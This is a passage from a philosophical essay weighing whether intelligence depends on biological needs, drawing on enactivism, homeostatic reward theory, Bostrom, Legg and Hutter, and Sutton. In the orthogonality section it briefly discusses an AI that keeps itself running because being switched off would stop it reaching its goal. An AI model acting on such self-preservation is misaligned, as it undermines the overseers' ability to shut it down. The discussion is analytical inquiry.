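Autopoiesis alone doesn't give a cell much of a point of view. The network either keeps going or falls apart, so by this standard a slowly starving cell is doing just as well as one surrounded by sugar. Ezequiel Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, therefore added a requirement he called adaptivity. An adaptive system can detect when it is heading towards the limits of what it can survive, and it changes course before it reaches them. A cell that detects a shortage of sugar and swims elsewhere is adaptive, unlike a merely robust cell, which withstands the shortage. It makes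 sense to say that things are going better or worse only for the adaptive cell. Di Paolo and Thompson (2014), in *The Enactive Approach*, think calling their approach "autopoietic" is potentially misleading, because it has extended the original theory and perhaps departed from it.

Critics doubt that this derives purposes from chemistry. *Living systems* points out that autopoietic theory itself treats life like any other natural phenomenon, without goals or intentions, and argues that enactivists have not justified adding them. A candle flame keeps its shape while wax and oxygen pass through it, and it goes out without them, but hardly anyone thinks that oxygen matters to the flame. An enactivist can answer that a flame doesn't make its own boundary or do anything to secure its supply of wax. The critic can then describe the bacterium's behavior in purely physical terms too. Sugar binds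 to a receptor, which sets off a chain of reactions, and the cell swims straight ahead for longer.

The objection is stronger against the third step of the argument than against the second. A cell survives under some conditions and dies under others, whatever an observer thinks, so it is reasonable to say that sugar is good for the cell. Water is likewise good for a tree, but it is much less clear that water matters to the tree. Barrett reviews later work on the subject, including the work on adaptivity, and finds that it still does not explain what value is or what part value plays in sense-making.

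Jonas tried to bridge this gap by appealing to our own experience of being alive. His critics say that he projected human inwardness onto other things. *Encounter and Otherness* defends him against parts of this charge but accepts that his account of how we encounter other beings is incomplete. Our own experience is decent evidence about cats, whose brains and behaviour are in many ways like ours, but poor evidence about bacteria.

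### Why a bacterium isn't as clever as a cat

Bacteria are another problem for the argument. They need food as badly as cats do, but they can't plan a hunt or remember where to find prey. If need produces understanding, we wouldn't expect creatures with equally pressing needs to differ so much in what they understand.

Enactivists can reply that the need to stay alive is necessary for understanding but not sufficient. Thompson describes the organisation of mind as an "enriched version" of the organisation of life, so he doesn't expect a bacterium to have everything a cat has. This is a fair reply, but it means that the need to stay alive can't explain why the cat is cleverer than the bacterium, since both have it. The difference must come from what the cat has in addition, such as a nervous system that can learn and predict.

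*Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from between these extremes, the worm *C. elegans*, which has fewer than 400 neurons. When researchers held a worm still and recorded from 109 of its neurons, the activity kept cycling through the patterns for crawling forward, reversing and turning. Pezzulo and colleagues interpret this as a minimal model of the worm's own movements, with little in it about the outside world. Animals with larger nervous systems also model places, objects and other animals. The worm and the cat both have to eat, and LeCun could say that the quality of their world models separates them.

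The argument also risks being true only by definition. If living is a process of cognition, as Maturana held, then a bacterium is cognitive and an LLM may not be, whatever either can do. That use of "cognition" is consistent, but it would be misleading to conclude from it that LLMs lack what people ordinarily mean by understanding, since people don't ordinarily think bacteria have it either.

### How much a mouse is worth

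Keramati and Gutkin's theory of reward gives an exact account of how need could make some things more relevant than others. In its full form, the drive is

D = (sum of |setpoint − level|^n)^(1/m)

The sum runs over every variable the body regulates, such as energy, water and temperature. The reward is still the amount by which an outcome lowers D. The numbers n and m determine how steeply the drive rises as the body moves away from its setpoint.

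If a cat has only one variable, its energy reserves, and n = 4 and m = 2, then the drive is the square of the deviation, because the formula raises the deviation to the fourth power and then takes the square root. Suppose that eating a mouse adds 20 units of energy.

| Energy before and after the mouse | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 40 below the setpoint to 20 below | 1,600 | 400 | 1,200 |
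| From 20 below the setpoint to the setpoint | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| From the setpoint to 20 above | 0 | 400 | −400 |

The same mouse is worth three times as much to the very hungry cat as to the slightly hungry one, and it is bad for the full cat. This fits the enactivists' point about sugar, that the value of food depends on the state of the creature that eats it.

Adding thirst shows how one need can reduce the value of meeting another. If the cat is 20 units below its setpoint for energy and not thirsty, the mouse is worth 400. If the cat is also 40 units short of water, the total drive is √(20⁴ + 40⁴), or about 1,649. Eating the mouse, assuming it supplies no water, brings the drive down to 1,600, so the mouse is now worth only about 49, even though the cat is just as hungry as before. Keramati and Gutkin cite evidence that animals behave this way. For example, hunger suppresses sexual behaviour,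 and a calcium shortage reduces the appetite for phosphorus.

The formula also predicts that animals will avoid risk. A few small deviations add up to less than one large deviation, so an animal does better with a steady supply of food than with a gamble that yields the same amount on average. In simulations, the model learned to prefer the steady option.

But animals don't measure their needs directly when they decide what to seek. Keramati and Gutkin describe an experiment in which thirsty animals first learned to press a green key for water. The experimenters then switched off the green key and introduced a yellow one. For some animals it delivered water to the mouth, and for others the same amount through a tube into the stomach. The animals that got water by mouth soon switched to the yellow key, while those with the tube never did, although the water was just as good for their bodies.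 Keramati and Gutkin infer that animals use taste and other sensations in the mouth to estimate how much a food or drink will help. This estimate is wrong for saccharin, which animals seek because it tastes sweet, even though it provides no energy.

What an animal treats as good can differ from what is good for its body. This raises a difficulty for the argument from need. If the animal learns from an estimate of its needs, the immediate cause of its learning is a signal in its brain, and a machine might have a similar signal without having the need.

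An enactivist can answer that the signal is about something only because the body behind it can die. The formula doesn't represent death. Keramati and Gutkin note that an animal can't recover once its body temperature passes 45°C, but in the formula 45°C is just further from the setpoint than 44°C. They ran 100,000 simulated agents for 1,500 steps each, starting 30 units from the setpoint with no knowledge of which states were dangerous. No agent strayed more than 61 units from the setpoint, but one that wandered a thousand units away would only have received a very large punishment and continued.

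The theory also doesn't explain where the setpoint comes from. In an animal, evolution has presumably set it at a level that keeps the animal alive, while in the simulations the programmers set it to zero. Researchers have since used the same formulas to model the appetite for salt and, in *Heterogeneous appetite patterns in depression*, differences in appetite between people. But *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* notes that it is still unclear how anyone might observe the drive function in a brain. The theory shows that need could rank the things around an animal by importance, but it doesn't rule out other ways of ranking them.

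### From regulating the body to thinking

Animals also act before a need arises. In another experiment that Keramati and Gutkin describe, researchers gave animals a signal and then an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. On the first day the animals' temperature fell sharply. Over eight days the fall gradually disappeared, because the animals had learned to warm themselves at the signal. On the ninth day the researchers gave the signal without the alcohol, and the animals became too warm.

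Biologists call this kind of anticipation allostasis. Pezzulo and colleagues place the system responsible for it at the top of the brain's hierarchy and treat that system as a world model that includes the body's interior. The brain can't observe a shortage of energy directly, so it infers one from signals such as those from the stomach and blood. It then uses whatever means it has to correct or prevent such problems. A person may sweat or walk into the shade to avoid overheating, or buy an umbrella before it rains. On this view, much of what an animal learns about the outside world is useful because it helps regulate the body.

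Regulating its body also gives the animal its standard of success. Pezzulo and colleagues use the example of the instruction "pass me the cup, but be careful as it is fragile". A robot needs a model of how cups break to follow it, but the model alone doesn't make a broken cup worse than a whole one. In animals, they argue, signals of good and bad arise from the body's own dynamics, so needs and goals are there from the start, while in most AI systems designers add them later.

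They then argue that more abstract thinking reuses the brain circuits that guide the body. Rats have cells in and around the hippocampus that fire when the animal is in a particular place. When researchers taught rats to hold down a lever while a tone rose in pitch and let go at the right note, some of these cells fired at particular pitches instead. People who had learned how competent and popular some fictional characters were showed a similar pattern of brain activity when they judged those characters, as if the characters were spread out on a map. Circuits that evolved to help animals find their way to food seem to be reused for processing sounds and judging people.

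This is good evidence about where abstract thinking came from, but it doesn't show that abstract thinking still depends on that origin, just as writing came from bookkeeping but doesn't depend on it. The brain's reuse of its navigation circuits even gives the other side some support, since it shows that the circuits can work on material unrelated to finding food. But the rats and the people still had needs, so the experiments can't show what the circuits would do in a system without needs.

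Pezzulo and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows which features of biological brains are essential and which are accidents of evolution. They think systems trained passively on data may come to represent space in much the same way as animals that explore it. *What General Intelligence Requires* tries to keep only the requirements that any general intelligence would have to meet, but humans are its only example, and one example can't show which requirements those are.

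### Damasio's gut feelings

Damasio makes a more limited claim than the enactivists. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), he argued that people can't reason well about their own lives without feelings that reflect the state of their bodies. He based this theory partly on patients with damage to the front of the brain, who did well on intelligence tests but made disastrous decisions.

His explanation, the somatic marker hypothesis, is that the brain links a kind of situation to the bodily reaction it caused, and that part of the reaction returns when a similar situation arises. Suppose a woman once lent money to a charming friend, and her stomach sank when she found out she had lost it. Years later, another charming friend asks her for a loan. She feels uneasy and drops the idea before she has worked out the odds. The feeling helps her reason by ruling out some options early and drawing her attention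 to others, so that she has fewer to consider. Without it, she might compare the pros and cons for hours, or make the loan because she could find no decisive argument against it.

This account of how a person finds some considerations relevant is easier to test than the enactivists' account of the cell, and it doesn't imply that bacteria think. A cat that once burned its paw on a stove might avoid the stove for the same reason the woman avoids the loan. In his later work, Damasio tied such feelings more closely to homeostasis, describing them as the mind's experience of how well the body is doing.

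The theory doesn't specify how much of a body the process needs. Damasio proposed a short cut, the "as-if body loop", in which the brain activates its representation of a sinking stomach without any change in the stomach. If that is enough to guide a decision, the brain is relying at that moment on a stored judgement that similar situations turned out badly. The critic in LeCun's design also stores such judgements, as estimates of future cost, although nobody has shown that a machine built this way would feel anything.

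Damasio can reply that the woman's brain would never have learned the link if her body hadn't reacted the first time, and that the body gives the judgement its meaning. The first point is about how she learned, and a machine might learn the same lesson from a number its designers supplied. The second point is closer to the enactivists' claim and faces the same objections. Somatic markers are therefore good evidence that practical reasoning needs some way to mark options as good or bad, but weaker evidence that the marks must come from a living body.

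### Computers that don't give a damn

In *Understanding Natural Language* (1979), Haugeland complained that computers "don't give a damn". Suppose a man in a story gives a false account of an accident, and his brother goes to prison for it. To understand the story, a reader has to see why, years later, the man can't look his brother in the eye. Haugeland argued that only a being that cares about who it is can care about guilt, self-respect or achievement, and that only such a being can really read.

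Haugeland's standard is much higher than the enactivists'. On their account, a bacterium that swims towards sugar makes sense of its surroundings, but it fails Haugeland's test because it has no self-respect to lose. The cat doesn't clearly pass either, since it cares whether it eats but shows no sign of caring what kind of cat it is. So even if Haugeland was right, his argument puts people ahead of both the cat and the LLM, without putting the cat ahead of the LLM.

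In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus asked how a mind finds what is relevant. He considered programs that stored facts and applied rules to them. Told that a man has put on his coat, such a program might have to decide whether the weather, the time, the man's job or the colour of the coat bears on what he will do next. Programmers can give it a rule for deciding, but the rule will have exceptions, which the program needs another rule to recognise, and so on. Dreyfus argued that people escape this regress because their bodies, needs and purposes already make some things stand out, so they never face a set of neutral facts. He concluded that a machine could share our sense of what matters only if it had something like our needs and our bodies.

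LLMs are the most serious problem for this argument, because they seem to pick out what is relevant. In the sentence "The trophy didn't fit in the suitcase because it was too big", a reader knows that "it" refers to the trophy. If "big" is changed to "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. Grammar alone doesn't determine this, and LLMs have handled such sentences well for years. They use a mechanism called attention, which calculates how much weight to give each earlier token and combines information from those tokens accordingly. Nobody writes rules for setting the weights. Training adjusts the calculation to make the network better at predicting text. Dreyfus's regress therefore doesn't apply to an LLM in its original form, since the network doesn't consult a rule about which rule to use.

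A defender of Dreyfus or Haugeland can say that this relevance comes from people. People wrote the text, and they wrote about trophies and suitcases because they wanted to pack. People also chose which answers to reward in later training. The LLM could learn what is relevant only because creatures with needs had left a vast record of what mattered to them.

This is true, but it weakens the case considerably, because it means that a system can pick out what is relevant without having the needs that first made it relevant. People also learn from others what is relevant. A child can learn that a red light matters from a parent who pulls her back from the kerb, without first being hit by a car. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the child does mind being hit.

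If the sense of relevance that a language model borrows from human writing is shallower than one that comes from an animal's needs, it should fail in situations unlike those people have written about. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh et al., 2024) provided some evidence of this by adding irrelevant remarks to school arithmetic problems. In one problem, a boy picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and gave 185. They may have learned that the numbers in arithmetic problems usually affect the answer. LLMs have since become far better at mathematics without acquiring any needs, so mistakes like this don't show that the models failed because they lacked needs.

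Creatures with needs also misjudge what is relevant. Animals work for saccharin, which has no calories, and a hungry trout will take an angler's fly, even though the mistake can kill it.

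## The case that intelligence needs goals but not life

Some computer scientists and philosophers define intelligence by goals and don't require biological needs. They consider a system intelligent if it is good at reaching goals, whether the goal is to catch a mouse or to checkmate an opponent, and whether the system runs on neurons or chips.

### A score with no term for life

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter turned their short definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a formula. An agent and an environment take turns, with the agent choosing an action and the environment responding with an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The reward lets the agent find out what its goal is. People can explain goals to each other in words, but Legg and Hutter point out that this doesn't work very well even with a dog or a cat.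 A trainer gives the dog treats instead, and the dog works out which trick earns them.

The formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, which is never more than 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with each extra bit. Σ adds up the weighted rewards over every environment of this kind that a computer could simulate, and the sum, Υ, is the agent's universal intelligence.

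Two games that Legg and Hutter describe show how it works. In both, the full reward is 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on. In the first game, the agent chooses "up" or "down" and earns the full reward whenever it changes its choice. An agent that always changes collects a total of 1, if its first choice counts as a change. In the second game, the agent stands at the bottom of a playground slide. It can rest, which earns a sixteenth of the round's full reward, or climb, which earns nothing. After climbing, it slides down in the next round and earns that round's full reward. An agent that always rests collects a total of 1/16. One that climbs at every chance collects 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 and so on, or 1/3. The complexities below are invented.

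| | Complexity | Weight | Short-sighted agent | Far-sighted agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing game | 3 bits | 1/8 | 1 | 1 |
| Slide game | 5 bits | 1/32 | 1/16 | 1/3 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.127 | 0.135 |

The short-sighted agent could be a cat and the far-sighted one a program, or the other way round, and the totals would be the same. The formula doesn't refer to a body, hunger or death. The reward might be a sardine for the cat and a number in memory for the program, but the formula uses only its size.

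The formula measures intelligence only in agents that pursue the reward on offer. A cat that has just eaten may ignore the sardine and get a low score, although it could have learned the game easily. Legg and Hutter concede that an agent without any goal might be intelligent "in an abstract sense", but its intelligence would be unobservable and make no practical difference. So they require a goal partly because they couldn't measure intelligence without one.

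The choice of weights is also open to dispute. Legg and Hutter base it on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people would continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated rule fits the same numbers and gives 58. Legg and Hutter want their measure to favour agents that make the simpler guess. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects this use of Occam's razor.

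By this measure, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue has very little intelligence, because it fails at games much simpler than chess. A cat might also score badly. A kitchen with a mouse in it presumably takes a far longer program to describe than a slide does, so it gets much less weight, and being superb at catching mice would add almost nothing to the cat's total. Nobody can check this, because no program can calculate K in general. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that building a practical test from the formula is not straightforward. The formula shows that intelligence can be defined precisely without mentioning life, but we can't use it to determine whether a cat is more intelligent than an LLM.

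### Any goal, even counting sand

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. He used "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end. He called his claim the orthogonality thesis because he pictured intelligence and final goals as axes at right angles. For example, a brilliant machine's only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

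He allows some exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that could rewrite itself and strongly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also says that an agent may not have a goal unless the goal is connected to how the agent makes decisions. For example, taping a note that says "count the sand" to a laptop doesn't give the laptop that goal.

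For enactivists, things matter to a creature because it needs to survive. In Bostrom's example, the reason to survive comes from a goal. The sand-counting machine may place no value on survival itself, but it can't count sand if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to keep itself running. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro had called such tendencies "drives". Bostrom thinks the word is misleading because it suggests a felt urge. People file their tax returns to stay out of trouble, but nobody would normally say they have a drive to do it.

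Some critics appeal to morality. *The Domain of Orthogonality* argues that if moral truths motivate by themselves, they would rule out a large share of the combinations of intelligence and goals that Bostrom allows. A sufficiently intelligent sand-counter would realise that it is wrong to bulldoze a village to reach the sand underneath, and would then not want to do it. Bostrom can appeal to David Hume, who held that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. Even if Hume is wrong, Bostrom says, a strong enough desire to count sand could override the moral belief, or a superb planner might lack the ability to grasp moral truths.

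Bostrom also separates intelligence from rationality, using an example from Derek Parfit. Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be extremely good at arranging for his pain to fall on Tuesdays. This reply works, but it narrows the thesis. Someone who thinks wisdom is part of intelligence can accept everything Bostrom says about planning and still reject the thesis as a claim about intelligence.

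*Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014) makes a different objection, that Bostrom never seems to define a final goal in his later book on the subject. It adds that his answers to critics depend on stable, overwhelming goals. Few people have such goals, and it isn't obvious that a machine able to learn would keep them. *Arguing Orthogonality, published form* defends a narrower thesis, partly by appealing to AIXI, the imaginary agent that would get the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure. AIXI can have essentially any goal, but no computer could run it, so the article also argues that if people can build machines as intelligent as themselves, they can build them with a very broad range of goals.

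Finding means to an end also seems to require wanting the end, so intelligence as Bostrom defines it may already include something like desire. But this shows only that a planner needs some goal, and it could be any goal, just as a route planner can work with any destination. The orthogonality thesis is about which goals can go with intelligence, and it assumes that a machine can have goals at all. Defenders of the need claim would want an argument for that assumption.

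### Survival as one hard goal among others

Ma and Narayanan come closer to giving one. They treat an agent as intelligent if it has four properties, and ask what each property requires.

- Motivation requires knowing the current state and a desired future state, so that the agent can rank what it perceives as better or worse.
- Prediction requires only statistics, as LLMs show when they predict text.
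- A grasp of causes requires acting and seeing what changes, in an environment with consistent rules. A network of files and websites has such rules.
- Learning from experience requires a way of valuing outcomes and a way of improving them. Programs have learned by trial and error to play chess and Go better than any person.

They conclude that three of the four properties require contact with some reality outside the symbols, but that none requires a body.

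They then turn to Damasio and to Maturana and Varela, and argue that survival is "just a difficult and long-spanning goal". Animals became intelligent because staying alive in a complex and changing world is hard, and a digital agent would need intelligence too if its goals and surroundings were demanding enough. This helps with the puzzle about bacteria. A cat and a bacterium both have to stay alive, but the cat does so partly by hunting animals that run away and hide, which is harder than swimming towards sugar.

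Ma and Narayanan illustrate their view with an imaginary language model agent that runs on a server and acts through the internet, keeping files as memory and writing programs to use as tools. A person gives it the goal of earning a certain amount of money by a deadline. The agent might look for websites where it can sell code fixes or data processing, create simple software to sell, compare what each line of business earns and expand the best one. The person transfers money and gets past bot checks, but only on the agent's instructions, and contributes no ideas. Ma and Narayanan claim that an ideal version of this agent could complete tasks as complex as those the person could.

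The agent isn't entirely independent of bodies, since it relies on the person's body whenever a website requires proof of being human. A bigger problem is that Ma and Narayanan assume computing power and energy are practically free. To a defender of the need claim, this assumption removes what matters. If the agent had to pay for its electricity out of its earnings, and the server deleted it when it ran out of money, it would have something a little like a metabolism. Ma and Narayanan could reply that the agent would look for customers in the same way whether or not it had to pay. The thought experiment makes this plausible but doesn't prove it, because they assume that the agent succeeds.

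### How much the definition settles

Ma and Narayanan's argument is valid. If the four properties are enough for intelligence, and something without a body can have all four, then intelligence doesn't require a body. But the premises depend on definitions. Ma and Narayanan chose the properties so that an agent with all four would satisfy five published definitions of intelligence, including Legg and Hutter's. All five are about what an individual can do, so it isn't surprising that being alive is not a requirement. *Universal Intelligence* also quotes the psychologist Anne Anastasi, who defined intelligence as the abilities "required for survival and advancement within a particular culture". If Ma and Narayanan had included her definition, they would have had to explain how something that doesn't need to survive could satisfy it. Legg and Hutter address this by treating survival as one kind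 of success.

Ma and Narayanan's account of motivation depends on what "desired" means. If a desired state is one that the agent ranks higher, any program with a reward has motivation. But if the agent must want the state, the need claim's defenders will say that only living things have desired states. Ma and Narayanan use the first meaning, since they regard caring as a human trait that intelligence doesn't require. They admit that other interpretations of their terms could lead to other conclusions.

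Other definitions make it even easier for machines to qualify as intelligent. In Western University's *Is Generative Artificial Intelligence Intelligent?*, Carson Johnston tries defining intelligence as carrying out functions flexibly and adaptively through interaction with an environment. This definition mentions neither life nor goals, and it allows humans, animals and machines to be compared on the same terms. Johnston concedes that it may be too thin to be useful.

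Definitions like these stipulate that drives are not part of intelligence, just as Maturana stipulates that life is part of cognition. Neither kind of definition can settle whether intelligence depends on drives functionally, because whether a system with no needs can reach goals as varied as a cat's is a question of fact. Chess programs show that such a system can reach one difficult goal, but not that it could reach the full range of goals a cat does.

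### Cleaning a kitchen instead of finding nuts

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) suggested in *Reward is enough* that intelligence and all the abilities associated with it arise from maximising a reward in a rich environment. If so, a goal with no connection to survival could produce a wide range of abilities. Their first example is a squirrel that acts to minimise its hunger, which requires it to recognise good nuts, decide where to bury them, remember the places and bluff other squirrels that might steal them. Their second is a robot rewarded only for a clean kitchen, which has to tell clean pans from dirty ones, remember where things go, notice from a conversation that a mess is coming and encourage small children to make less of it.

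Hunger and cleanliness have little in common, yet both seem to require perception, memory, planning and some social skill. Silver and colleagues conclude that pursuing any of a large number of rewards could produce much the same abilities. A squirrel that maximised its number of offspring instead of its food would still have to climb trees. On this view, hunger explains the squirrel's intelligence only because food is hard to get in a forest, and a different reward that was equally hard to get would lead to similar intelligence.

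The evidence comes mainly from AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing. It received a reward of 0 until the end of each game, then 1 for a win or −1 for a loss. From this it learned new openings, how to connect separate local battles and when to play safe. This is good evidence that one simple reward can produce several skills, although a Go board is much simpler than a real environment such as a kitchen.

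Herbert Roitblat objected in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) that the hypothesis is too vague to mean much, and that its defenders keep asserting it instead of testing it. It is certainly easy to describe any behaviour afterwards as maximising some reward. Silver and colleagues anticipate this objection and make a stronger claim, that many ordinary rewards would produce intelligence even though nobody designed them to. A robot that learned to reason with children when it was rewarded only for clean pans would strongly support that claim.

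The hypothesis also leaves little inside the agent itself. Silver and colleagues count everything outside the decision-maker as environment, including its body, so the squirrel's stomach is part of the environment, like the nuts. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, criticise their field for concentrating on environments and neglecting agents, and they question whether maximising a single reward can capture every goal. An enactivist would agree that the field neglects agents. Having several needs doesn't by itself refute the idea of a single reward, though, since Keramati and Gutkin's formula combines hunger and thirst in one number.

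### Whether an LLM has a goal

Richard Sutton, one of Silver's co-authors and a winner of the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, shared this view of reward and concluded that LLMs are on the wrong track. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he called having a goal "the essence of intelligence" and said that LLMs have none. When Patel suggested that their goal was to predict the next token, Sutton replied that this isn't a real goal because it doesn't change the world. He added that an LLM can't tell during a conversation whether it has said the right thing, and doesn't adjust when the other person's answer is unexpected.

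None of this requires life. Sutton told Patel that the reward is "arbitrary" and could be winning at chess or, for a squirrel, getting nuts. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 conversation *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he said a machine that learns from experience could exist entirely on the internet. He would therefore accept Ma and Narayanan's digital environment, but not an LLM as the agent in it.

He is right about the training objective, at least for a base model. The training text is already written, so a prediction can't affect what comes next. Training reduces the network's errors, but the network takes no steps to make the text easier to predict. The process that shapes a system can favour one thing while the system pursues another, or nothing at all. For example, natural selection favoured cats that left more kittens, but a cat stalking a mouse isn't trying to have kittens.

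A user's instruction can give an LLM a goal. Legg and Hutter used rewards because a goal can't be explained to a cat in words, but an LLM can follow a written request. Suppose someone asks an AI agent to buy a train ticket to Lyon for under €50, arriving before noon. The first website has sold out, so the agent tries a second, finds a fare that is too high and looks for a route with a change of trains. If the user changes the destination to Dijon, the agent changes its search. It organises its actions around bringing about a particular state of the world, in which the user has the ticket. That is enough for the agent to have a goal, even though it doesn't need the ticket itself.

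An agent that imitates ticket buyers well enough to get a ticket has still bought one, though Sutton could object that it is only imitating what people do. This objection is stronger if the agent can handle only obstacles that people have often written about.

Reinforcement learning weakens the charge further. Patel pointed out that developers had trained models to solve Mathematical Olympiad problems, and Sutton conceded that those models can have the goal of finding a proof. But he said mathematics was different because it consists of working out consequences, whereas an agent has to learn about the physical world by acting in it. Programming is in between. Whether a program runs correctly doesn't depend on what a person would have written, so a model trained by testing its programs learns from the results of its actions as well as from human examples.

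Sutton's remaining complaint is that an LLM's connection strengths never change while people use it. Javed, his former student and current business partner, qualified this by noting that new text does change the model's temporary state, and that the software company Cursor has retrained models on its users' data. But this objection is about learning, and a person who could no longer form lasting memories would still have goals, such as getting food. The objection does bear on Ma and Narayanan's fourth property, which they define loosely enough to include changes an agent makes outside itself. An agent that writes "the Lyon site is unreliable" in a file and consults it next week has learned something by their standard, but not by Sutton's.

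### Goals from someone else

If the agent does pursue the ticket, the fact that the user supplied that goal doesn't show that it isn't the agent's own. A cat didn't choose to be hungry either, since evolution gave it that drive, and an employee can work intelligently on a plan that her manager thought of. One commenter under *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* argues that an intelligent servant is conceivable, and that bacteria have goals without being intelligent. The commenter accuses Sutton of confusing intelligence with life, which is unfair to someone who thinks the reward can be anything. The servant is also a weak example, because a human servant has a life of her own and serves for wages, out of loyalty or for some other reason that matters to her. An LLM has no such reason, as far as anyone knows.

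A goal might instead be an agent's own if it is closely tied to the rest of what the agent does, as Bostrom's condition about decision-making suggests. A cat's hunger affects what it notices, what it learns and how long it keeps trying, and the hunger returns after every meal. An instruction to buy a ticket can guide every step an AI agent takes, but its effect ends with the task. The tendencies that reinforcement learning produces last longer, because they are in the connection strengths and affect many tasks. Developers could presumably make an agent's goals last longer and affect more of its behavior without making it alive.

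That would not change who suffers if the agent fails. A cat that never catches anything starves, unless someone feeds it. If the agent never finds a ticket, the user misses a meeting and the agent is no worse off. Someone who says that a goal is an agent's own only if failure would be bad for the agent is repeating the need claim, this time about goals. That may be a reasonable definition of "own", but it doesn't follow that the agent is any worse at finding tickets. To show that, a defender of the need claim would have to identify mistakes the agent makes because failure isn't bad for it.

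## Difference in kind or difference in degree

Even if someone found such mistakes, the cause could be either that the agent has too little of something a cat has plenty of, or that it lacks that thing altogether. People have debated the same question about animals and humans since Charles Darwin wrote in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that the difference between their minds is "certainly one of degree and not of kind". Darwin found memory, curiosity, love and some reason in other animals. He also pointed out that an ape's mind is much further from a lamprey's than from a person's.

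### Sixteen icons and two

Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008), in *Darwin's mistake*, accept that human minds evolved in small steps, but argue that a large gap now separates them from all others. Many animals learn general rules about how things look and behave. Only people, in their view, also reason about the relations themselves. A small child can see that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, although a nest looks nothing like a doghouse.

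Some animals seem to pass tests of this ability. In one test, an animal that sees the pair AA has to choose BB over CD, because AA and BB each consist of identical items. If it sees EF, it has to choose GH over JJ. Joël Fagot and colleagues gave a version of this test to two baboons and two people, using sets of 16 icons that were either all alike or all different. Both species learned to match the sets and could do it with new icons. The researchers then cut the sample from 16 icons to two. The people did about as well as before, but the baboons did no better than chance when the two icons were different, even though they did as well as before when the icons were the same.

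Penn and colleagues explain this by proposing that the baboons judged how much variety a set contained. Entropy, one measure of variety, is 4 bits for sixteen different icons but only 1 bit for two. It is 0 for any set of identical icons. A baboon that relied on variety would therefore recognize a matching pair easily but have trouble telling a different pair from a matching one. It could pass the original test without any idea of sameness as a relation.

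This explanation is clever and fits the errors well, though the sample was only two baboons. Wasserman's own experiments with pigeons and baboons supplied some of the evidence, and in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds* (2008) he thought that Penn and colleagues might be dismissing animals too quickly. In *Taking symbols for granted?*, Lupyan (2008) asked whether external symbol systems such as language produce the gap between humans and other animals, and Gentner and Christie (2008) argued that language and an inborn capacity for relations strengthen each other.

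Their suggestion matters for LLMs, which learn from an enormous amount of language. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) describe a 2023 study, co-written by Holyoak, in which LLMs matched or beat the average person on new analogy problems. If that result is sound, the LLM may be closer to us than the cat is in the ability that Penn and colleagues think sets people apart. LeCun puts the cat ahead because he is comparing a different ability.

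Penn and colleagues also doubt that a bigger brain alone could have produced human reasoning, partly because LISA, a computer model that can reason about relations, needs an extra system for representing them in addition to a simpler one. Yet they say in a note that all differences in biology are ultimately a matter of degree, and that the gap looks sharp largely because the intermediate species have died out. They use "discontinuity" to mean a large gap in what minds can do, and Darwin could accept much of that view.

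### Ice, water and steam

The philosopher Mortimer Adler draws this distinction more clearly in *Intellect* (republished in 2020). Two runways differ in degree if one is longer. A triangle and a circle differ in kind because only the triangle has angles. But some differences in kind result from an underlying difference in degree. People can walk on ice, swim in water and inhale steam, but all three consist of the same molecules moving in different ways. Heating ice past a threshold turns it into something people can swim in. Adler calls this a superficial difference in kind. In a radical difference in kind, no underlying difference in degree explains why one thing has a property and the other lacks it.

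Adler thought that people differ radically from other animals because they have concepts. A dog can learn to respond to triangles when it sees them, but he thought only a person could understand what triangles are when none is present. He argued that a concept is universal, since the concept of a triangle covers every possible triangle, while everything physical is particular. He concluded that a physical brain could not be enough to produce a concept. The philosopher Judith Economos replied in *Identity and "The Difference"* (Economos, 1968) that a brain can have a particular thought about a universal, just as a speaker can utter a particular instance of a word. Her reply seems right, and without his argument about universals, Adler has little reason to call the difference radical. He admitted that he hesitated to name any other radical difference in nature, because he expected someone to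 find a difference in degree beneath it.

Adler accepted that a machine could prove him wrong. In a 1966 lecture, *The difference it makes*, he said that if a machine could hold a conversation in ordinary English, this would show that matter is enough for conceptual thought and that people differ only superficially from animals. LLMs now hold such conversations every day. Adler might have asked for a longer or harder test, but he probably did not expect machines to get this far.

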